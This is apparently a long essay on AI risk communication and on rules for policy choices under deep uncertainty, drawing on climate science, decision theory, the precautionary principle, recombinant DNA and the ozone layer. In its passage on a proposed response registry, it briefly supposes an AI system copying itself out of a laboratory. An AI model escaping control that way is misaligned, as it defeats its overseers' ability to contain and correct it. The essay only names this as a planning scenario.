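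Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists tend to understate climate change because they value restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic result seem to need more evidence than a dull one. A scientist who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen may also lose more respect than one who fails to predict a disaster that does. But some errors went the other way. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it withdrew in 2010. Brysse and colleagues chose which forecasts to discuss, so their examples show that the tendency exists but not how common it is.

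We have some reason to expect the same tendency in AI. Coxon's description of executives who soften their language in public fits it closely. Most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as climate scientists underestimated sea-level rise. But many of those forecasters answered anonymously or had money to gain from accuracy, so they were probably mistaken rather than afraid of embarrassment.

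AI researchers also do not share a single professional culture of the kind Brysse and colleagues describe. A researcher who predicts extinction may seem eccentric at a machine learning conference, while one who puts the chance at 0.1% may seem complacent among people who work full-time on existential risk. Social pressure could therefore push the two groups' public estimates further apart than their private ones. Climate researchers could check old forecasts against thermometer and satellite data. For AI catastrophe, the best available test may be to compare the answers people give anonymously with those they give to the same question under their own names.

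The fear of raising a false alarm may be partly vanity, but it is also reasonable, because false alarms can do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different proportions of false tornado warnings. Where the proportion was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people than expected, presumably because people had learned to ignore the warnings.

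This gives experts a reason to be accurate, but not a reason to sound calm. If an expert correctly forecasts a 10% chance of disaster, nothing will happen nine times out of ten, so the absence of a disaster does not make the forecast a false alarm. But the public may remember only the warning, especially if newspapers leave out the number. To avoid this, experts have to state how unsure they are, and many worry that doing so will make the public trust them less.

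### What admitting uncertainty costs

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested that worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as an unemployment rate or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range around it, and others also read a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

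Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements caused most of the fall, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little. One possible reason is that a range limits how wrong the figure could be, whereas a reader told only that a number is uncertain may imagine any amount of error.

Later experiments suggest that false confidence can reduce trust more than admitting uncertainty does. Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave people in Britain either a certain or an uncertain announcement about Covid-19 vaccines, then told them that the vaccines might work less well than expected. Those who had read the certain announcement lost more trust. An AI developer who calls a model safe runs a similar risk if testers later find a serious flaw.

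Honesty may still make a message less persuasive. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), John Kerr and colleagues gave people either a persuasive text or a balanced one that stated risks, benefits and uncertainties. Readers trusted the two vaccine texts about equally. They trusted the balanced text on nuclear power more, but readers of the persuasive one were more likely to vote for new power stations. A campaigner who wants a particular law might therefore do better by hiding doubts, at least until someone reveals them.

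None of these experiments closely resembles the problem of AI risk. An official statistician might say that unemployment is between 4.1% and 4.5%, but the two groups in the 2023 debate on AI risk were much further apart, and they disagreed about the reasons as well as the number. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found across 48 experiments that ranges and margins of error usually had neutral or positive effects on the audience, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. Someone who reports candidly on AI risk has to describe such disagreement.

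### Words for likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has spent decades trying to state uncertainty consistently. Since 2010 its authors have used one scale for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. The likelihood scale gives everyday words a fixed numerical meaning.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
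| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. Authors choose a level based on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how well the evidence and the experts agree. The two scales are similar to a probability and the weight of evidence behind it. In Knight's urn example, both people could say the next ball is about as likely as not to be red, but only the one who had counted the balls could say so with very high confidence.

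Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood terms. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one, so both were too close to 50%. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the intended meaning, though many still got it wrong.

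Readers can also easily confuse low confidence with low probability. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that, if emissions are very high, it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and marked this as low confidence because scientists understand the collapse of ice sheets poorly. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the IPCC thought such a rise was very improbable, and so be reassured by an honest statement about weak evidence.

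The IPCC's likelihood scale would work badly for AI catastrophe. After their debate, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%, yet both could call an existential catastrophe "unlikely" on this scale. The sceptics' figure also fits a narrower term, "exceptionally unlikely", but that term covers everything from 1% down to zero, including the one in a million that some people would defend. Forecasters who disagree about rare disasters need numbers, or at least a scale with many more categories for low probabilities.

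The International AI Safety Report does not use the IPCC's scales. It mostly uses ordinary language, describes gaps in the evidence and notes where experts disagree. This avoids false precision in a field with so little data, but readers have to guess what the words mean. When the report calls it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, one reader may give each outcome a chance of about one in three, while another gives dramatic acceleration only 5%. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, explained what they meant by "weakly plausible".

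The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and the IPCC works under a similar rule. Bengio and colleagues also refrain from recommending particular policies. This restraint makes it easier for governments with opposed interests to accept the same account of the evidence. But it also keeps these bodies from giving a full candid assessment, because they cannot say which policies they think the evidence calls for. A member who thinks a particular measure is urgently needed has to say so elsewhere.

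## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown

Even if every expert were completely candid, a government might learn only that the chance of serious harm lies somewhere between 0.1% and 25%, and it would still have to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. The rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same facts, as an invented example shows.

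A government is deciding how to treat a new kind of AI system whose hazard is either low or high. It can let companies proceed, allow development under conditional rules such as compulsory safety tests, or impose a long moratorium. The numbers in the table represent everything the government cares about, including money and lives. Conditional rules lose a little value if the hazard is low and prevent most of the damage if it is high. The moratorium eliminates most of the benefits, and some damage still occurs because a few developers ignore it.

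| Option | Result if the hazard is low | Result if the hazard is high |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Conditional rules | 85 | −300 |
| Long moratorium | 20 | −50 |

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the chance that the hazard is high, proceeding has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. Conditional rules have an expected value of 85 − 385p, and the moratorium has one of 20 − 70p. Proceeding has the highest expected value when p is below 15/715, or about 2.1%. Conditional rules have the highest from there up to 65/315, or about 20.6%, and the moratorium has the highest above that.

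A government that knows only that p is between 0.1% and 25% could defend any of the three options by picking a convenient number. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, thinks governments facing such uncertainty about the climate should still make the best estimates they can and maximise expected value. If the government's best guess is 1.5%, proceeding has a higher expected value than conditional rules by about 4. But if the right figure is 25%, proceeding is worse by about 164. Relying on a guess seems unwise when the possible loss is so much larger than the gain.

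A supporter of expected value can answer that a government worried that the risk could be 25% should have included that worry in its estimate. If there is a one in ten chance that 25% is right, and 1.5% is right otherwise, the estimate should be about 3.9%, and conditional rules have the highest expected value. This is a good answer when the government can say how likely the higher figure is to be right, and the other rules are meant for cases where it can't.

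### Maximin and minimax regret

Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are −1,000, −300 and −50, so the person chooses the moratorium. The rule doesn't require estimating any probabilities.

The drawback is that maximin considers only the worst result of each option, so it would still favor the moratorium if proceeding were worth a million in the low-hazard case. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so someone who follows maximin has to stay in New York. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, also describes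 maximin decisions as often too conservative.

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the difference between the result of the option chosen and the best result available in the same circumstances. A person following this rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the hazard is low, the best option is to proceed, so the regrets are 0 for proceeding, 15 for conditional rules and 80 for the moratorium. If the hazard is high, the moratorium is best, and the regrets are 950, 250 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 950, 250 and 80, so a person following the rule again chooses the moratorium. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* cites work by Iverson (2012), who applied minimax regret to climate policy without assuming how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide or how much damage warming does.

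Each rule would give the same answer whether high hazard were almost certain or almost impossible, because it doesn't use what the government knows about p. Both rules have versions that use a range of probabilities. For maximin, the government finds each option's lowest expected value across its range for p, and chooses the option with the highest. For minimax regret, it finds how far each option's expected value falls below the best available at the same p, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In this example, the government needs to check only the two ends of the range, 0.1% and 25%.

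| What the rule compares | Proceed | Conditional rules | Long moratorium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | −1,000 | −300 | −50 | Moratorium |
| Largest regret | 950 | 250 | 80 | Moratorium |
| Worst expected value, p from 0.1% to 25% | −175 | −11.25 | 2.5 | Moratorium |
| Largest regret in expected value, same range | 178 | 14 | 79 | Conditional rules |

Conditional rules do best on the last measure because they are a close second at both ends of the range for p. They are about 14 worse than proceeding if p is 0.1%, and about 14 worse than the moratorium if p is 25%. The moratorium is much worse than proceeding if p is 0.1%.

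### How one number changes the verdict

These verdicts depend heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. Suppose a moratorium would drive development to countries with no safety rules at all, so that its high-hazard result is −150 instead of −50. Its worst expected value falls from 2.5 to −22.5, and the range version of maximin now favours conditional rules. The verdict switches once the high-hazard result falls below −105, and nobody could estimate that result closely enough to know whether it is above or below this threshold.

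A change in the benefits can matter as much. If proceeding is worth 200 in the low-hazard case instead of 100, the largest regrets in expected value become about 103 for proceeding, 114 for conditional rules and 179 for the moratorium, so the government should proceed. The same change raises the highest p at which proceeding has the best expected value from 2.1% to 14%. If proceeding is still worth 100 but a moratorium delays so many cures that its low-hazard result is −200, the moratorium's largest simple regret is 300, and conditional rules win under ordinary minimax regret too.

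The ends of the range also matter. If the experts had said 0.1% to 20%, the worst expected value would be 8 for conditional rules and 6 for the moratorium, which reverses the result in the third row. The range version of minimax regret is less sensitive to this change, and favours conditional rules until the upper end passes about 46%. Whoever sets the upper end may therefore be making the decision without realising it.

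### Robust decision making

The table also took a good deal of work to construct, because someone had to think of the three options and decide that two levels of hazard were enough. Helgeson points out that the usual decision rules start from a finished table, while the methods engineers and policy analysts have developed for deep uncertainty mostly help people construct one. A coarse division such as "low" and "high" is easier to assign probabilities to, but it groups very different outcomes together. The high-hazard column might cover anything from a wave of cyberattacks to human extinction.

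Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, lets analysts choose a policy without first agreeing on how likely different futures are. They use a computer model to test a policy in many possible futures, find out where it fails, and then change it.

Mogensen and Thorstad explain the method through a study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which simulated energy users with different preferences make choices that affect the economy, which then affects their later choices. They compared a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They used a single value for numbers that evidence had fixed, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industry, and a range for the others. This produced far too many combinations to run, so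 a search program picked 1,611 to represent the rest.

Robalino and Lempert then varied the five unknowns that mattered most and recorded each policy's regret in every future. They looked at what the high-regret futures had in common to learn when each policy was a mistake. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either new technologies offered large economies of scale or people could learn about them by adopting them. In the last step, analysts search the wider set of combinations for counterexamples, use those to design better policies, and repeat the whole test.

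The same procedure improves the invented example. Conditional rules had a high-hazard result of −300 because the safety tests were assumed to avert 70% of a loss of 1,000. An analyst could instead vary that share from 0% to 100%, vary p from 0.1% to 25%, and calculate the expected value for thousands of combinations. If p is 10%, the rules do more harm than good only when the tests avert less than about 24% of the loss. If p is 25%, they do more harm than good when the tests avert less than about 75%. The government would then know that the value of the rules depends heavily on the quality of the tests, but only if the hazard is fairly likely.

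The government might therefore add a clause that halts development when testers find specified signs of danger. Suppose false alarms reduce the low-hazard result from 85 to 80, while timely halts improve the high-hazard result from −300 to −180. The worst expected value of the revised rules is then 15, compared with 2.5 for the moratorium. Their largest regret in expected value is about 19, compared with 26 for the original rules once the revised rules are an option. Both range-based rules favour the revised policy, so the government no longer has to decide which of them is right. This is the most attractive feature of the method, but it works only when someone can think of a better policy.

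### Attempts to use it for AI

Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method, now recommends it well beyond climate policy. His *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) argues that when surprises are certain, analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024) similarly warns that treating complicated risks as simple can produce long controversies and commitments that are hard to adjust. AI seems like an obvious area in which to apply the method, but most attempts so far use its ideas without its simulations.

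In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate measures that would be useful whenever very capable AI arrives from those that make sense only on one timetable. They put technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination in the first group, and strict near-term safety requirements in the second. This is a sensible way to sort policies, but they based it on argument and did not test it against simulated futures. They also concede that many of these preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. Robust decision making is meant to find and correct this sort of weakness.

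FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where two members of Congress and a group of experts discussed "no-regrets" actions that the American government could take. Hardly any actions meet the technical definition of "no regret", because they would have to be the best choice in every possible future. None of the three options in the example comes close to that. The phrase usually means that a measure is cheap and likely to be useful, and it would be clearer to say so.

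Companies and governments that disagree about the probability of a disaster can still tell one another what they would do if it began. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of such plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as an AI system that copies itself out of a laboratory but does not go on to improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses, and the registry would look for gaps and conflicts. Mengesha cites experiments with climate change games in which players stopped investing in prevention when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, partly because they no longer expected others to invest. The registry could reduce doubt about what others will do, although a company has little reason to reveal plans that would restrict it later.

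RAND has also tested responses with people instead of software. Girven reports 52 sessions, each using one of nine crisis scenarios about artificial general intelligence, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Human players can do things that no programmer thought of. But nine scenarios are very few compared with 1,611, and nobody can replay a session with only one assumption changed.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* comes closest to a plan for the full method. Its author knew of nobody doing such work on AI governance. The proposal compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a game of Othello by working out the opponent's most likely moves, which is useless once the opponent does something else. A better preparation would be to test general strategies in billions of games and learn when each one loses. The author wants software that would generate tens of thousands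 of possible futures, so that research groups would have responses ready for events such as a blockade of Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made.

The proposal lists some of its own difficulties. Governments and companies keep important developments secret, so a warning sign may appear only when it is too late to prepare. If many research groups used versions of the same model, they would all be unprepared for whatever it left out, whereas groups that plan separately make different mistakes. AI companies could also run the model to anticipate what campaigners will do.

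A more serious difficulty is that the method still needs a model of what each policy does. Engineers planning a reservoir know how rain fills it, but nobody knows how much a licensing law would change the chance of losing control of an AI system, or even which features of the law would matter. Comparing several rival models helps if one of them resembles the truth, but even 10,000 runs will not reveal a danger that every model omits.

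### Whether robustness needs hidden probabilities

Simulations can show where a policy fails, but decision makers still need a rule for choosing among policies. The developers of robust decision making tend to recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures or probabilities. This rule is hard to defend by its successes. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the method is too new to have a track record on policies whose results take decades to appear, and that the failures of older methods don't show that this one is better than its rivals. They therefore ask whether the rule makes sense in principle.

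Philosophers sometimes picture a range of probabilities as a committee in which each member holds one of them. In the example, one member thinks p is 0.1%, another thinks it is 25%, and the rest hold every value in between. Under the range version of maximin, the most pessimistic member decides alone. A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected values, which still ignores the members in the middle. It favours the moratorium only if the worst value gets more than about 82% of the weight. Another rule permits any option that at least one member considers best, so all three options are allowed. A stricter rule requires every member to consider the option best, and no option meets that condition.

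Mogensen and Thorstad think it is wrong for one or two of the probabilities in a range to have so much influence over the choice. The natural remedy is to choose the option that has the highest expected value under the most probabilities, as the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in 1966. Conditional rules have the highest expected value for about 74% of the range from 0.1% to 25%, compared with 18% for the moratorium and 8% for proceeding, so Starr's method selects conditional rules.

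That count treats the step from 1% to 2% as equal to the step from 24% to 25%. It would be just as reasonable to count by doublings, which treats the step from 1% to 2% as equal to the step from 10% to 20%. Proceeding is then best over 55% of the range and conditional rules over 41%, which reverses the earlier result. The experts' evidence does not settle which way to count, and choosing one looks very much like deciding how probable each value of p is, which the government was assumed to be unable to do.

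The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if the government can judge how likely each value in its range is, it no longer needs the range. For example, treating all values from 0.1% to 25% as equally likely gives an average of about 12.6%, which the government could use to calculate ordinary expected values. Robust satisficing would then be a roundabout way of using a single probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to this objection, which assumes that one member of the committee is right and that the government doesn't know which. Some philosophers think that when evidence is vague, the correct state of mind is the whole range of probabilities, and no number within it is the true answer. On that view, counting members would measure how widely an option is supported, without implying that any member is probably right. This is coherent, but it doesn't fit how supporters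 of robust decision making usually talk. They say the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist.

The more common practice of counting futures does not avoid assumptions about probability either. Exactly one future will happen, so an analyst who prefers the policy that succeeds in the most simulated futures seems to be treating them as equally likely. This is less of a problem when analysts use the simulations only to find a policy's weak points. They can learn that conditional rules fail when the tests are poor without any view about how often the tests will be poor.

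### Settling for good enough

It is also unclear why anyone should aim for an acceptable result when a better one is available. The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing to people who look at options one at a time and would have to pay to keep looking, such as someone selling a house. That reason hardly applies to a government that can compare all its options at once. The philosopher Michael Slote defended settling for less even when a better option is known, using the example of a dying man who can have any wish and asks for his family to be comfortable instead of rich. But a rule that permits this might also permit choosing a climate policy that is acceptable in every future when another policy is better in all of them. To avoid this, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest requiring a robustly acceptable option and then using other grounds to choose among those that qualify.

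They find a better defence of robust satisficing in the theory of voting. Suppose 60% of a committee prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each member votes for one favourite, the combination wins. But if someone splits the combination into two versions, one with a slightly larger subsidy, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. The outcome should not depend on how finely someone has divided the options. If members can instead approve every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will approve both, and the problem largely disappears. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, while Starr's rule works like voting for a single favourite.

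This defence requires "acceptable" to mean the same thing whatever other options are on the list. Supporters of robust decision making usually define it as low regret, which can change when options are added or removed. In the example, the moratorium's largest simple regret was 80, the lowest of any option. A subsidised race to build the system could be added to the list, worth 300 if the hazard is low and −2,000 if it is high. Nobody following the rule would choose the race, since its largest regret is 1,950. But adding it raises the moratorium's largest regret to 280, while that of conditional rules stays at 250, so someone following the rule would now choose conditional rules over the moratorium.

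Lempert and colleagues defend regret by saying that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, particularly for catastrophes. If runaway warming were going to make the Earth uninhabitable whatever anyone did, it would be a catastrophe even though nobody would have anything to regret.

A fixed standard has its own problem, because someone has to set it, and the choice affects which option qualifies over the widest range. If an expected value of at least 0 is acceptable, the moratorium qualifies across the whole range, conditional rules only while p is below 22%, and proceeding only while it is below 9%. If the standard is 30, the moratorium never qualifies, and conditional rules qualify most widely. If it is 80, proceeding qualifies most widely. In these cases the ranking doesn't depend on how the range is measured, since the stretch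 where one option qualifies always includes the stretches where the others do. In a situation as bad as the runaway warming, every option would fall short, so the rule would rank a policy that saved a billion people for a time no higher than one that saved nobody.

Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods, including ones based on full rankings, need no standard of acceptability. Their argument shows that robust satisficing is a reasonable rule, but not that it is the best one.

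### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties use a precautionary principle instead of any of these calculations. In its weak form, the principle is that a lack of certainty about a serious danger is no reason to put off preventing it. Governments endorsed a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992. That version applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and covers only cost-effective measures. Almost every rule described so far is compatible with the weak principle. For example, maximizing expected value favors conditional rules once p passes 2.1%, far below certainty. The weak principle doesn't specify how much to do.

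Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, moved toward this form by placing the burden of proof on those who propose the activity. The call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe has the same structure.

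The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argues in *Laws of Fear* that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precautions and doing nothing, because each carries risks. A ban on genetically modified crops might leave people hungry, and a slow system for approving medicines might let patients die while they wait. By the same reasoning, supporters of a moratorium on AI would have to show that it will not delay a cure that would have saved millions. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, such as vivid disasters, and overlook others, such as the loss of a medicine that nobody invented.

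This objection is decisive against the strong principle if "serious harm" covers any harm that anyone can imagine. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a usable version has to state how bad the harm must be and how much evidence for it is needed, and then apply the same test to the precaution. Suppose the test is whether an action has a scientifically plausible route to human extinction. If proceeding with AI meets this test and the moratorium does not, the principle forbids proceeding and permits the moratorium. If both meet it, the principle gives no answer under this test. The principle can therefore be consistent, but people would still have to agree about which routes are plausible.

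In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) treats precaution as maximin for special cases. He argues that governments should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when they have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and when the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. They should also consider only realistic outcomes, since otherwise an absurd fear would count as much as a reasonable one. Sunstein accepts a similar rule for catastrophes, provided that governments take the cost of precaution into account.

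Under Gardiner's conditions, the person in Harsanyi's example doesn't have to turn down the better job, because they care a great deal about it. It is much less clear that the conditions support a moratorium on AI. Experts lack reliable probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable, but people who expect AI to cure most diseases care very much about the gains that a moratorium would give up. Those who think life without advanced AI is already good enough can accept Gardiner's conditions, but those dying of an incurable disease may not.

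Guarding against the worst case also does not require a ban. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who cannot tell what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers, or how quickly. The policy that does best under the worst possible course of learning charges a fixed fee to take part and sets a hard limit on how far development can go. Below the limit, it adds no further tax on research, because that would distort the developer's response to bad news. The limit is needed because, when disasters are rare, each year without one can make the developer slightly more confident, until it continues work that the regulator, holding the same belief, would stop. Without the limit, the harm in the worst case can be arbitrarily large.

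If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit as its confidence changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that both sides start with the same known probability that the technology is harmful, which limits how widely the result applies. The policy is meant for a regulator who can roughly estimate the hazard but can't monitor what the developer is learning.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

People often defend precaution by arguing that preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues accept this argument for some security measures, but warn that its extreme form can justify almost any amount of spending. They add that the losses from excessive caution are easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued.

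Expected value can be abused in the same way. If all three high-hazard results in the example were a million times worse, the moratorium would have the highest expected value whenever p was above about one in 4 million. Some real arguments also combine tiny probabilities with huge stakes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) estimated that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If preventing a future life is as bad as ending an existing one, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

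Bostrom's earlier paper *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows where such reasoning can lead. An unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal an enormous reward in return for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, but the mistake is surprisingly hard to identify.

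One option is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in 5,000, but this can miss large combined risks. If a factory has 1,000 machines, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion, each chance falls below the limit, yet together they make an explosion about 10% likely. Another option is to cap how much any outcome can count, but near the cap even a huge number of additional deaths would hardly matter.

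Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2021) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every rule for weighing small chances of enormous prizes has unattractive implications. Suppose someone would always give up a hundredth of their chance of a prize to make the prize ten times larger. Each trade looks good, but after 1,000 of them the chance has fallen from certainty to about one in 23,000. To avoid ending up with a nearly hopeless gamble, the person has to refuse one of these attractive trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

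Restricting a technology can also risk catastrophe, just as allowing it can. There is a tiny probability that a moratorium on AI would leave humanity unable to stop a natural disaster that AI would have prevented. The expected value of a moratorium then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either, so the rule gives no practical guidance even to someone who accepts it in principle. Maximin doesn't help either, because it compares the worst outcomes without regard to how improbable they are.

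This is a serious problem for anyone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion and demands drastic action because so many future lives are at stake. It matters much less at the probabilities most forecasters give. The LEAP experts' median for slow progress is a 2% chance of catastrophe. A measure that removed a twentieth of that risk would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000, and people routinely take precautions against dangers of that size.

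## How earlier technology risks were handled before they were understood

A government that has settled on a decision rule still has to decide when to use it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there may be no good time. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Los Angeles, for example, had already developed around the car when a scientist traced the city's smog to exhaust fumes in the 1950s.

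Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised choosing technologies that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, which usually means small units, low fixed costs and several options kept open. The same advice applies to rules, because restrictions can also be mistakes.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds it less of an obstacle than it sounds. A new kind of factory may emit a pollutant that regulators already understand, so they can act before people fall ill. The dilemma is most serious when the harm itself would arise in a new way, as with recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer, particle colliders and mirror-image bacteria.

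### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning experiments with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague worried that the genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

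In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one kind gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Many scientists objected, but Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium.

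About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether research on recombinant DNA should resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) acknowledged that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether added DNA would help them survive. It said early estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". The meeting nevertheless agreed that most research should resume, with stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and that a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, should wait. The precautions would be strict at first and change as people learned more.

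One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. The rules that followed required some experiments to use strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive an escape. This was less reassuring for large experiments. Ten litres of dense culture can hold around 10 trillion bacteria, so about 100,000 might survive a spill. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to defer work on more than ten litres if the DNA could make harmful products.

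The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These were not laws, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the NIH later relaxed them. The NIH reissued them in December 1978, lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

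Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, remembered this restriction as harder to correct than it looks. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting out a procedure for making them, and then had to deal with lawsuits, public hearings and an environmental impact statement. The molecular biologists who wrote the rules had also consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely the standard strain was to start an epidemic.

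In 2004, Berg said that scientists had performed hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. This is good evidence that the usual experiments are safe, but it doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argues that people should judge the Asilomar meeting only by what its participants could have known.

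Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local restrictions around Boston helped commercial biotechnology to operate there. The scientists at Asilomar concentrated on accidents and largely left out biological weapons, an omission that *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls significant and under-studied. A treaty banning such weapons came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly continued to develop biological weapons, using genetic engineering.

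### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable, nonflammable, and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability lets CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Sunlight there breaks them apart, releasing chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

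The theory was plausible, but the size of the danger was unclear. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, and by 1984 it had lowered that estimate to 2–4%. A government waiting for the science to settle might have concluded that the problem was going away. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause.

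Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would link chlorine to ozone loss. They agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century and to limit trade in them with countries that did not join. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments had accepted real costs to prevent a danger that still rested on theory.

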